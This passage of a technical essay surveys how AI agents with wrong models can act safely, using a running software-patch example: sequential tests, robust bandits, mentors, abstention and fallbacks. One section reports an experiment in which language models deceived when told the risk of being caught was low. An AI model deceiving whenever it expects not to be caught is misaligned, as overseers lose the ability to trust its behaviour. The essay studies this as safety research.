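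*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It first considers a model that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Raters approve of agreement with one probability and of correction with another. The model represents the raters with a single parameter θ, the probability that they approve of agreement, and takes the probability that they approve of correction to be 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent raters who usually approve of both.

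Suppose raters approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of honest ones. A model that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, expects honesty to succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that is always honest learns θ = 0.2 and stays honest. A model that mixes the two comes to favor agreeing if it agrees more than 75% of the time, and honesty if it agrees less often than that. If raters instead approve of only 20% of agreeing answers and 40% of honest ones, each choice makes the other look better, and the model alternates. A model with correct beliefs would settle on honesty whenever raters preferred it, but with these beliefs honesty is the only lasting outcome when raters approve of honest answers more than half the time and agreeing ones less than half the time.

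The second case is closer to the patch. The model can take a modest sure reward, or it can deceive, which brings a large gain if it succeeds and a large loss if someone catches it. Its estimate of the chance of being caught must stay within a fixed range. If the top of that range is too low to deter deception, the model deceives forever, because getting caught can't raise its estimate any higher. Likewise, an agent whose models allow a crash rate of at most 1% keeps installing a patch that crashes 3% of the time.

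If the range includes both encouraging and discouraging values, behaviour depends on what the model tries. A model that deceives learns that the risk is high and stops, but one that never deceives learns nothing about the risk and so can't rule out any belief in the range. Similarly, if the patch agent with models at 1% and 10% has no outside data, it gets no evidence against the 10% model while it refuses the patch, so it keeps refusing. Refusing is good if the true chance is 3% but wasteful if it is 1%.

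Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models learned without retraining, from a record in the prompt of their last ten choices and rewards. The first experiment varied the two approval rates over a ten-by-ten grid, with 50 rounds at each point and ten repetitions. The models were reliably honest only where the theory predicted it. Results varied widely between runs where both rates were high, and the models switched often where both were low.

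This pattern fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. A learner that repeats rewarded choices and switches after failures would also stick to one option when both yield high rewards and switch often when neither does. The experiment therefore does not establish that the models hold the false belief that the theory describes.

In the second experiment, the reward was 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for failed deception, so deception had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being caught was below 45%. Prompts gave the models one of three beliefs about that chance. Models told to expect a low risk deceived almost every time, even when the true risk was close to 100%, while those told to expect a high risk almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. Models given a wide range of beliefs deceived at rates between these two, and less often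 as the true risk rose, but they often still deceived when it was above 45%.

The researchers conclude that designers should build pessimistic beliefs into AI systems instead of only adjusting rewards. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the models may have treated the stated beliefs as instructions. The proposal also has the drawback of any permanent veto. A designer wants an agent to refuse to deceive when there is no risk of being caught, but a maintenance agent with the same fixed pessimism about crashes would refuse every patch, including the safe ones.

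### Testing the whole set

An agent that compares its models only with one another never finds out that all of them are wrong. It has to compare them with something outside the set to learn this. A designer also wants to check the result of that comparison after every observation without raising more and more false alarms.

Statisticians now often build such tests from a betting game, which *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a model at odds that would be fair if the model were true. If the model is true, the sceptic cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This follows from Ville's inequality, used earlier in the proof for the Bayesian oracle. A designer who raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

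To test a set, the sceptic keeps a separate account against each model, and the designer watches the smallest account, as *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) suggests. If one of the models is true, the smallest account can't exceed the account against that model, so the 5% limit still holds. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that every valid test of a set is the smallest of a collection of valid tests, one for each model. But combining the best test for each model does not always give the best test for the set.

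For the patch, suppose the sceptic bets as if the chance of a crash were 3%, and 9 of 300 installations crash.

| | Account against the 1% model | Account against the 10% model |
|---|---|---|
| Each crash multiplies the money by | 3 | 0.3 |
| Each clean installation multiplies it by | 0.980 | 1.078 |
| Money after 300 installations | 52 | about 57,600 |

The smallest account holds 52, enough for an alarm at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which requires 100. Dividing the other account by this one gives the same 1,100 to 1 ratio that led the agent to trust the 1% model. Yet these data also favor a steady 3% over the 1% model by 52 to 1.

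A real sceptic does not know to bet on 3%, but can learn the figure along the way. After k crashes in n installations, the sceptic bets on a crash chance of (k + ½)/(n + 1) for the next one. The smallest account is then the probability that this running forecast gave to the data, divided by the highest probability that any model in the set gives them. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, developed likelihood-ratio tests of this kind for sets that older methods could not handle. Because the sceptic has to learn the figure, the smallest account holds only about 2.4 after the same 300 installations. If crashes keep coming at 3%, it reaches 20 after about 480 installations and 100 after about 610.

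No test can be much quicker than a certain limit. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, recalls a result for tests that are certain to reject a false set eventually. Their expected number of observations is at least

ln(1/α) / (relative entropy from the truth to the closest model).

For the patch, this gives about 228 installations at the 5% level and 350 at the 1% level. Shekhar shows that, under some conditions on the set, the test with the running forecast comes as close as possible to this limit when α is very small.

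The agent that drops models is likely to discard the 10% model and install the patch before the alarm sounds, because evidence that the 1% model is better than the 10% model accumulates at 0.023 per installation, while evidence that both are wrong accumulates at only 0.013. At a true chance of 2%, the first rate is about twelve times the second. A designer can make the agent wait longer before it drops a model, but no single waiting time is long enough for every possible truth.

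An alarm can also occur when the patch is worth installing. If the true chance of a crash were 1.5%, the test would eventually reject the set, though only after at least 2,700 installations on average, and the patch would still be worth 0.47 per installation. The designer could instead test the claim that matters, which is that the chance of a crash is at most 1.96%. If the true chance is 3%, rejecting that claim at the 5% level takes at least 1,240 installations on average. Showing that the set is wrong therefore takes far fewer installations than showing that the patch loses money, which is a reason to stop at the first alarm. If the agent collects the data by installing the patch itself, 228 installations already cost about 240.

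Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for P against P^c*, prove that a single test can cover a whole set of models if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the set is compact, as any finite set is. The test keeps false alarms below α for every model in the set and is certain to reject every truth outside it. They also prove that if some models in the set come arbitrarily close to the truth in relative entropy, no test can detect that the truth is outside the set more often than it raises false alarms.

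### An agent that worries when its models fit badly

A test gives a yes-or-no answer. Lanzani instead lets the evidence of misfit adjust the agent's caution gradually. The agent uses the relative-entropy penalty described in the previous section, averaged over its models with their current weights, so no single model has a veto. What is new is that the penalty parameter θ depends on the data:

θ = c / (average log-likelihood ratio).

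The ratio compares the best fit of any plausible distribution with the best fit of any of the agent's models, and the designer chooses the constant c. The worse the agent's models fit the past, the larger the ratio and the smaller θ, so the agent trusts its models less and becomes more cautious.

If the agent's models put the chance at 1% and 10% and the true chance is 3%, the agent comes to rely on the 1% model, and the average ratio tends to 0.0132. With c = 1, θ tends to about 76. The agent then values the patch at −0.12 and refuses it. If the true chance were 1%, the ratio would tend to zero and the agent would come to value the patch at 0.98. An agent with θ fixed at 76 would refuse the patch in both cases.

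Lanzani justifies the formula with two requirements. The agent should be *safe*, meaning that its long-run average payoff is almost as good as the best payoff it could have guaranteed against every outcome. It should also be *consistent*, meaning that it does almost as well as possible when its models are almost right. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility is not safe. Suppose it can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out, and its two models put the chance of heads at 90% and 40%, while the true chance is 60%. The 40% model fits better, so the agent ends up betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per bet, whereas staying out would lose nothing. A maxmin agent would stay out at first, but it would make the same bet once it dropped the 90% model.

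If the best-fitting model does not depend on the agent's actions and a continuity condition holds, some value of c makes the agent both safe and consistent to any desired accuracy. Rules that always react to misfit much more slowly or much more quickly fail one of these requirements in some problems. If none of the agent's models is true and its behaviour settles, the speed of the reaction also determines which behaviour it settles into.

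| Reaction to misfit | Long-run behaviour | Patch with a true chance of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow | Trusts the closest model, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium | Installs |
| In proportion | Uses the penalised rule around the closest model | Refuses if c is below about 1.08 |
| Too fast | Takes the worst case over every distribution that gives no probability to outcomes its models rule out | Refuses |

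An agent of the third type would refuse the patch even if the true chance were 1.01%, because any lasting misfit eventually drives its concern to the maximum. Lanzani compares this agent to people who expect small samples to match the true frequencies.

Lanzani contrasts the approach with a rule that Epstein and Schneider proposed in 2007. Their agent takes the worst case over its beliefs but discards any belief whose fit to the data is less than a fixed fraction of the best belief's fit. A cut-off of this kind removed the 10% model from the patch agent's set. The rule only compares beliefs with one another, so it cannot detect when all of them fit badly. Lanzani reports that no version of it meets both requirements.

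The designer still has to choose c, and no value suits every problem. With c = 1, the agent accepts the patch at true chances of up to about 2.9%, although it loses money above 1.96%. Setting c to about 0.3 lowers that limit to 1.96%. But the likelihood ratio measures misfit in both directions, so with c = 0.3 the agent also refuses the patch if the true chance is below about 0.28%, even though the patch is then safer than either model predicts.

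If the agent learns about crashes only by installing patches, its behaviour may never settle. Each day it leaves the system alone goes as expected, which lowers the average misfit and restores its confidence. It then tries the patch again, sees more crashes than its models predict, and stops. With c = 0.3 and a true chance of 3%, it installs the patch on about 28% of days in the long run and loses an average of about 0.3 per day. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain why a central bank might alternate between cautious and aggressive monetary policy. A smaller c reduces the losses but makes the agent more likely to refuse a good patch whose crash rate its models get slightly wrong.

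### What no test can detect

Every method in this section relies on the models making different predictions about something the agent has observed. Marinacci and Massari give an example in which they don't. An agent draws balls of three colours, *a*, *b* and *c*, from an urn. Both of its models give *a* a probability of 1/2. One gives *b* 3/8 and *c* 1/8, and the other does the reverse. Every ball drawn is *a*, so the two models fit equally well after any number of draws. An agent that starts with weights of 30% and 70% on them never revises those weights and keeps giving *b* a probability of 20%. An agent with the opposite weights keeps giving it 30%.

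A test of the set would quickly detect a problem here. A sceptic who bets everything on *a* doubles the money at each draw and passes 20 after five. But the alarm concerns how often *a* comes up, so it doesn't help the designer decide which model is right about *b* and *c*.

In other cases the observations give no warning. Suppose the agent's model gives the patch a constant 1% chance of causing a crash. In reality the chance is 1% until the machine's security certificate expires, and then the patch erases the backups. Until that day the model gives every observation its true probability, so any test that reports before then is as likely to raise an alarm as it would be if the model were true, which is at most the false-alarm rate of 5%. Lanzani's agent measures no misfit and becomes more confident every day. Observing millions of installations would not change this unless some of them were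 on machines whose certificates had already expired.

The same fact can help the agent if the dangerous possibility is already in its set. Cohen and Hutter's proof depends on it, because no data from before the event can count against the false model that copies the true one until the event and predicts zero reward afterwards. A model in which the backups disappear would survive any likelihood cut-off that the 1% model survived, and it would keep blocking the patch until the certificate expired, whether or not the backups were in danger. Past data cannot settle whether to include such a model, so the designer has to decide from knowledge of how the patch works or from a trial that deliberately triggers the event, such as setting the clock forward on a spare machine.

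## Arranging a fallback, and promises that need no model set

When a test rejects every model in the set, or one model blocks every action, the agent still has to do something. Ideally it would have an *unconditional guarantee*, a promise that holds in any environment, and such guarantees exist for forecasts.

Suppose ten experts forecast, for each machine in turn, whether the patch will bring it down, and an agent combines their forecasts into one. After each installation the agent sees the result and gives every forecast a loss between 0 and 1, such as the squared error. The agent's *regret* is its total loss minus the best expert's. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues analysed such forecasters without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

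A standard method gives each expert the weight e^(−η × total loss so far), where η is a small positive number, and forecasts the weighted average. To bound the regret over T rounds with N experts, we can follow the sum of the weights. It starts at N and never falls below the weight of the best expert. In each round its logarithm drops by at least η times the agent's loss, minus η²/8. The agent's losses therefore cannot grow much faster than the best expert's, or the sum would fall below that expert's weight. Rearranging gives the bound in *Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013):

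regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8.

Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. A million experts would raise the bound only to about 263.

Like the bound for Bayesian prediction, this bound compares the agent only with its experts. If all ten experts put the chance of a crash at 1% or less, every weighted average of their forecasts is also 1% or less, so the agent never forecasts the true 3%. Its regret stays low, but it installs the patch if it acts on its forecasts.

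### From forecasts to actions

A forecaster can score every expert because it sees the outcome whatever it predicted, but an agent that acts sees only the result of the action it took. If it doesn't patch a machine, it never learns whether the patch would have crashed that machine.

The agent can get around this by trying each option from time to time, provided that no single trial does too much harm. But according to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), the regret then grows with the square root of the number of options, whereas for forecasts it grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In 10,000 rounds, an agent with a million options can try at most 1% of them.

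A harder problem arises when the environment reacts to the agent's actions. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* gives an example with two experts, where one always recommends one action and the other always recommends another. The agent loses nothing as long as it repeats its first action, but any sensible learner soon tries both.

Suppose that after the first switch the agent loses 1 in every round, whatever it does. An agent that switches in round 10 loses almost 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, while following either expert from the start would have lost nothing. The agent's regret is still close to zero under the usual definition, because that definition compares the actions in the rounds as they occurred, and after the switch both actions lost 1 in every round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that this definition has no natural interpretation when the environment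 adapts to the agent.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, instead define *policy regret*, which accounts for the environment's reactions to the agent's actions. They prove that if those reactions can depend on all past actions, no algorithm that sees only the results of its own actions can keep policy regret growing more slowly than T. If the environment's memory is limited, so that only recent actions affect the results, the agent can repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory. Most of each block then reflects only the current action. For the patch, repeating actions would work if operators restored the system the day after a crash, but not if a crash permanently erased the backups.

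### Two buttons

The simplest irreversible choice involves two buttons. One gives the agent a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and the other ends all reward. The agent must press one in the first round, with no way to tell them apart. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

Let p be the probability that the agent presses the left button. Over T rounds, its expected regret is

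- (1 − p)T if the left button is the good one;
- pT if the right button is the good one.

These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Over 10,000 rounds, every agent has an expected regret of at least 5,000 in one of the two environments, whereas a forecaster can promise a regret of at most 107 in every environment. The agent cannot avoid this by learning, because the only informative observation comes after the choice.

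Even an agent whose model set contains exactly these two environments, and therefore the true one, cannot have low regret in both. It can still promise an expected total of at least 5,000 under either model by tossing a fair coin. The impossibility applies to promises that compare the agent with someone who already knows which button is which.

Some theorists settle for a promise about the long run. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) accepts that traps rule out bounded regret in general and requires only that the agent eventually make the best of whatever situation it is in. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard, since every policy is then equally good. The standard can also encourage recklessness, because an agent sure to meet it in general environments must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it,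 according to a proof cited in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026). The 2019 result also assumes that the environment is computable and that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead.

A useful promise about actions therefore needs some assumption. A designer can assume the agent can recover from every mistake, give it enough knowledge to avoid the fatal ones, or let it ask someone for help.

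### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy and Pathak study *robust bandits*, a repeated-choice setting where mistakes are recoverable. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each action, so it specifies the environment only in part. One hypothesis is true, and in every round an adversary may choose any distribution that hypothesis allows. The learner's benchmark is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis.

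Suppose one hypothesis about the patch is that the chance of a crash stays between 0.2% and 1%, and another is that it stays between 1% and 3%. Both allow the chance to change daily within its range. The best worst case is 0.98 per patch under the first hypothesis, from installing it, and 0 under the second, from leaving the system alone. A learner with low regret doesn't need to predict the daily changes to earn an average of at least nearly 0.98 per patch if the first hypothesis is true, or at least nearly 0 if the second is.

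In one linear case, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient learner whose regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The actions and outcomes are points in balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking an action to its average outcome. The learner repeats one action until the average outcome moves too far from what its current estimate of the equations allows. It then revises the estimate, and it makes only about log T such revisions.

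Small changes make the problem NP-hard. For example, it becomes NP-hard if the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over finitely many outcomes. Ordinary bandit algorithms still work when there are few actions.

The remaining assumption is that one of the partial hypotheses is true. This is easier to defend than assuming that a complete model is true, but if the chance of a crash sometimes reaches 5%, both hypotheses about the patch are false and the promise no longer holds. In this setting, the same actions are also available in every round and there is a limit to how bad a round can be, so it does not cover the two buttons.

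### Handing control to a mentor

For irreversible choices, the agent can ask a mentor, as the pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* does. That agent asks whenever its worst-case value is zero, so it asks for help when every action is vetoed. It also asks when its estimate of the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the estimate is 0.9 and the worst case is 0.3, the gap is 0.6 and the agent asks with probability 0.3.

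The mentor must be available at every step but need not be able to recognise dangers, as long as the mentor would not cause them. This matters because a supervisor may fail to spot a harmful plan that they would never have followed themselves. The proofs do not assume that the mentor is safe. The safety theorem covers only events that the agent causes, so its practical value depends on who takes over when the agent asks.

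The agent uses the same models to decide whether to ask as it does to decide how to act. In the patch example with the two original models, suppose the mentor would leave the system alone, which is worth 0. Under both models, installing is worth at least 0.98, so the agent sees no advantage in asking and installs a patch whose true value is −1.06. A designer can reduce this risk by having the agent also call the mentor when a test of the whole set raises an alarm. But the test needs time to work and cannot warn of an event that has no precedent in the data.

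Ebtekar and Cohen's agent judges plans by a single weighted average over all its models instead of by the worst case. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of the models allow a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new plan and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 999 and the agent earns 0.9 per step. If the agent sees more than a 1-in-10,000 chance that a new plan leads to −999 per step forever, it rejects the plan, even if the plan would otherwise earn 1 per step. If even its best plan has a value of −1 or less, the agent gives the mentor control.

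The agent also hands control to the mentor at random so that it can learn from the mentor. At step t it does this with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor keeps control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The share of steps under the mentor's control tends to zero, but slowly. With γ at 0.99, the mentor is in control about 88% of the time around step 10,000 and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

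In return, Ebtekar and Cohen can show how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, which was not possible in the earlier paper. The number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse off than if it followed that mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). However, the guarantee weakens roughly with the square of L, because their bound on the total squared shortfall includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L at 999, this term alone exceeds the largest possible total until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps have passed.

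The comparison with the mentor also starts from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that had already ruined its prospects would do as well as a mentor in the same position, so the performance bound means little without the safety theorem. That theorem concerns simple events that have never happened before, and its bound no longer depends on how complex the true environment is. But the agent's definition still includes the true environment among its models.

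If an agent has several mentors, the promise covers only actions that all of them would avoid. Adding a reckless mentor to a panel of careful ones therefore weakens the promise.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that uses no models of the environment. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances over all rounds is the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes these chances. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

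The paper proves that a mentor alone is not enough. Without further conditions, any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret that tends to 1, the largest possible value. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections and makes the correct action in each section independent of the others, so an agent that asks in only a few sections has to guess in the rest.

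Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and 1,000 sections, and a wrong guess adds an average of 0.025 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If half the guesses are wrong, the agent has about a 29% chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor avoids it with certainty. With 100 million rounds and a million sections, a wrong guess adds a thousandth as much to the chance of catastrophe, but there are 10,000 times as many wrong guesses, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about four in a million.

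Plaut and colleagues add two conditions that make a good guarantee possible:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that an ordinary online learner could learn. The class must be simple by a standard measure, and under the weaker of the two measures in the paper, the situations must also not be too concentrated.
- Using the mentor's action from a similar situation is nearly as safe as using the right one. If the distance between the situations is D, the chance of catastrophe differs by at most L × D, where L is now a fixed number. They call this *local generalization*.

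The agent weights the candidate policies, much as the forecaster weights its experts, and asks the mentor at random times to update the weights, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the policy it has drawn proposes an action that the mentor has never shown it in a similar situation, which keeps the loss from each mistake small.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, over a million rounds in which situations vary along one dimension and L equals 1, the agent asks about 100,000 times and departs from the mentor's choice about 100 times. Each departure adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so the total is at most about 1%. Both this total chance and the share of rounds in which the agent asks tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

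A year later, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. They run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point, so if the agent presses the wrong button, its regret includes all the reward it loses as a result. An agent that almost always acts as the mentor would in the situations it meets also tends to reach the situations the mentor would reach. Therefore, if the agent's added chance of catastrophe is at most r, its regret in total reward over T rounds is at most about T × r. Since r tends to zero, the average regret per round does too.

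Both guarantees become weak when situations vary along many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the 2025 bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks is T^(−1/22) after T rounds, ignoring constants, so it falls to a tenth only after 10²² rounds. Most of the questions serve to cover the space of situations, and the researchers suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce their number.

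These results replace the assumption about the environment with one about the mentor, whose policy must be in the agent's class. That may be easier to arrange, since a designer can choose the mentor and, if necessary, give them a simple procedure to follow. The similarity condition is harder to defend, because the agent has to measure distances perfectly. The researchers compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not yet exist. If the agent compares machines by hardware and software version but ignores when their security certificates expire, a machine whose certificate has just expired looks familiar. The agent then applies the patch without asking the mentor, and the patch erases the backups.

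The promise also depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues write that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Doing nothing when no mentor is available

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain, which earns 0 and teaches it nothing. Otherwise, the agent can follow an existing policy that works in familiar situations. That policy earns at most 1 per round but can lose any amount, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

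Caution is necessary in this setting. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance from the familiar ones is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution cannot always prevent large regret. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, all at a distance of 10,000 from anything familiar. Acting might earn 1 each time or lose 9,999 each time, and the agent cannot tell which without trying. It may lose 9,999 if it acts even once, or give up 10,000 in total if it never acts. This is almost the two-button problem again, except that the agent now has a safe option.

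Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting wherever it already has evidence of harm. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average regret tends to zero. As with the mentor results, the regret bound gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

The assumption that abstaining always earns 0 is crucial here. It is reasonable for a program that can decline to answer, such as consensus sampling, which abstains when its models overlap too little. It is less reasonable for an agent that looks after a running system, because doing nothing also has consequences there.

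### When the status quo gets worse

Under the unanimity rule, the agent falls back on the status quo. If its model set contains the true environment, the agent never does worse than the status quo on average. An agent that never acts keeps this promise whether or not the set contains the true environment. But doing no worse than the status quo is worth little if the status quo is deteriorating.

Suppose the patch closes a security flaw that attackers have just found. The chance of an attack is 0.01% on the first day, 0.02% on the second, and so on. Each attack costs 100, after which operators restore the system. Installing the patch on the first day prevents all the attacks and has an expected cost of 1.06, because the true chance of a crash is 3%. The expected cost of waiting is as follows.

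| Days without the patch | Expected loss from attacks |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 4.65 |
| 100 | 50.5 |

After 15 days, the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected loss from the patch. Now suppose the agent has two models, the true one and a false one that predicts a 5% chance of a crash and no attacks. Under the false model the patch is worth −3.1 and waiting is worth 0, which is enough to block the patch every day. After 100 days the agent has lost an expected 50.5 but has kept its promise, since it has done no worse than the status quo.

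A maxmin agent that compares whole 100-day plans would install the patch, because the lowest value is −3.1 for installing and −50.5 for waiting. A rule that treats the status quo as one option among several can therefore be safer than one that gives it priority. But if every model in the set predicts no attacks, the maxmin agent waits too.

The designer can also limit how long the agent may wait. If a person has to review the decision after 14 days, the agent loses at most about 1.05 by waiting until then. This figure depends on how fast the attacks increase, so a designer who doesn't know the rate should choose an earlier date.

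Disconnecting the machine from the network may be an even better fallback. If doing so causes a loss of 0.05 per day and stops all attacks, the total loss over 100 days is 5, about a tenth of the loss from waiting. The designer can justify this fallback without knowing how often the patch crashes or how quickly the attacks will increase, but needs evidence that disconnecting the machine stops the attacks.

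The fallback must also still be available after the agent acts. If an alarm sounds after the patch has erased the backups, the agent can no longer return to the earlier state. A copy of the system stored elsewhere would let the agent return, and the designer can test the copy before the first installation.

### What each approach promises and assumes

| Approach | Promise | Remaining assumption |
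|---|---|---|
| Forecasting with expert advice | Total loss close to that of the best expert | The forecaster sees every outcome and losses are bounded; the promise has little value if every expert is poor |
| Acting in long blocks | Average loss approaches that of the best fixed action | The effects of past actions wear off |
| Long-run optimality | The agent eventually makes the best of its situation | The environment is computable; the agent may already have ruined its prospects |
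| Robust bandits | Average reward approaches at least the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis | One partial hypothesis is true, and no action does lasting harm |
| Bayesian agent with a mentor | The agent eventually does about as well as the mentor and is unlikely to be the first to cause a new, simple event | The true environment is among the models, and a safe mentor is always available |
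| Asking in unfamiliar situations | The chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's | The mentor's policy is in a known, learnable class, and the agent can tell which situations are similar |
| Abstaining in unfamiliar situations | Average reward approaches that of the better choice, acting or abstaining, in each situation | Abstaining is harmless, rewards change gradually, and situations come from one fixed distribution |
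| Always keeping the status quo | Exactly what the status quo provides | None for the relative promise; for safety, the status quo must itself remain safe |
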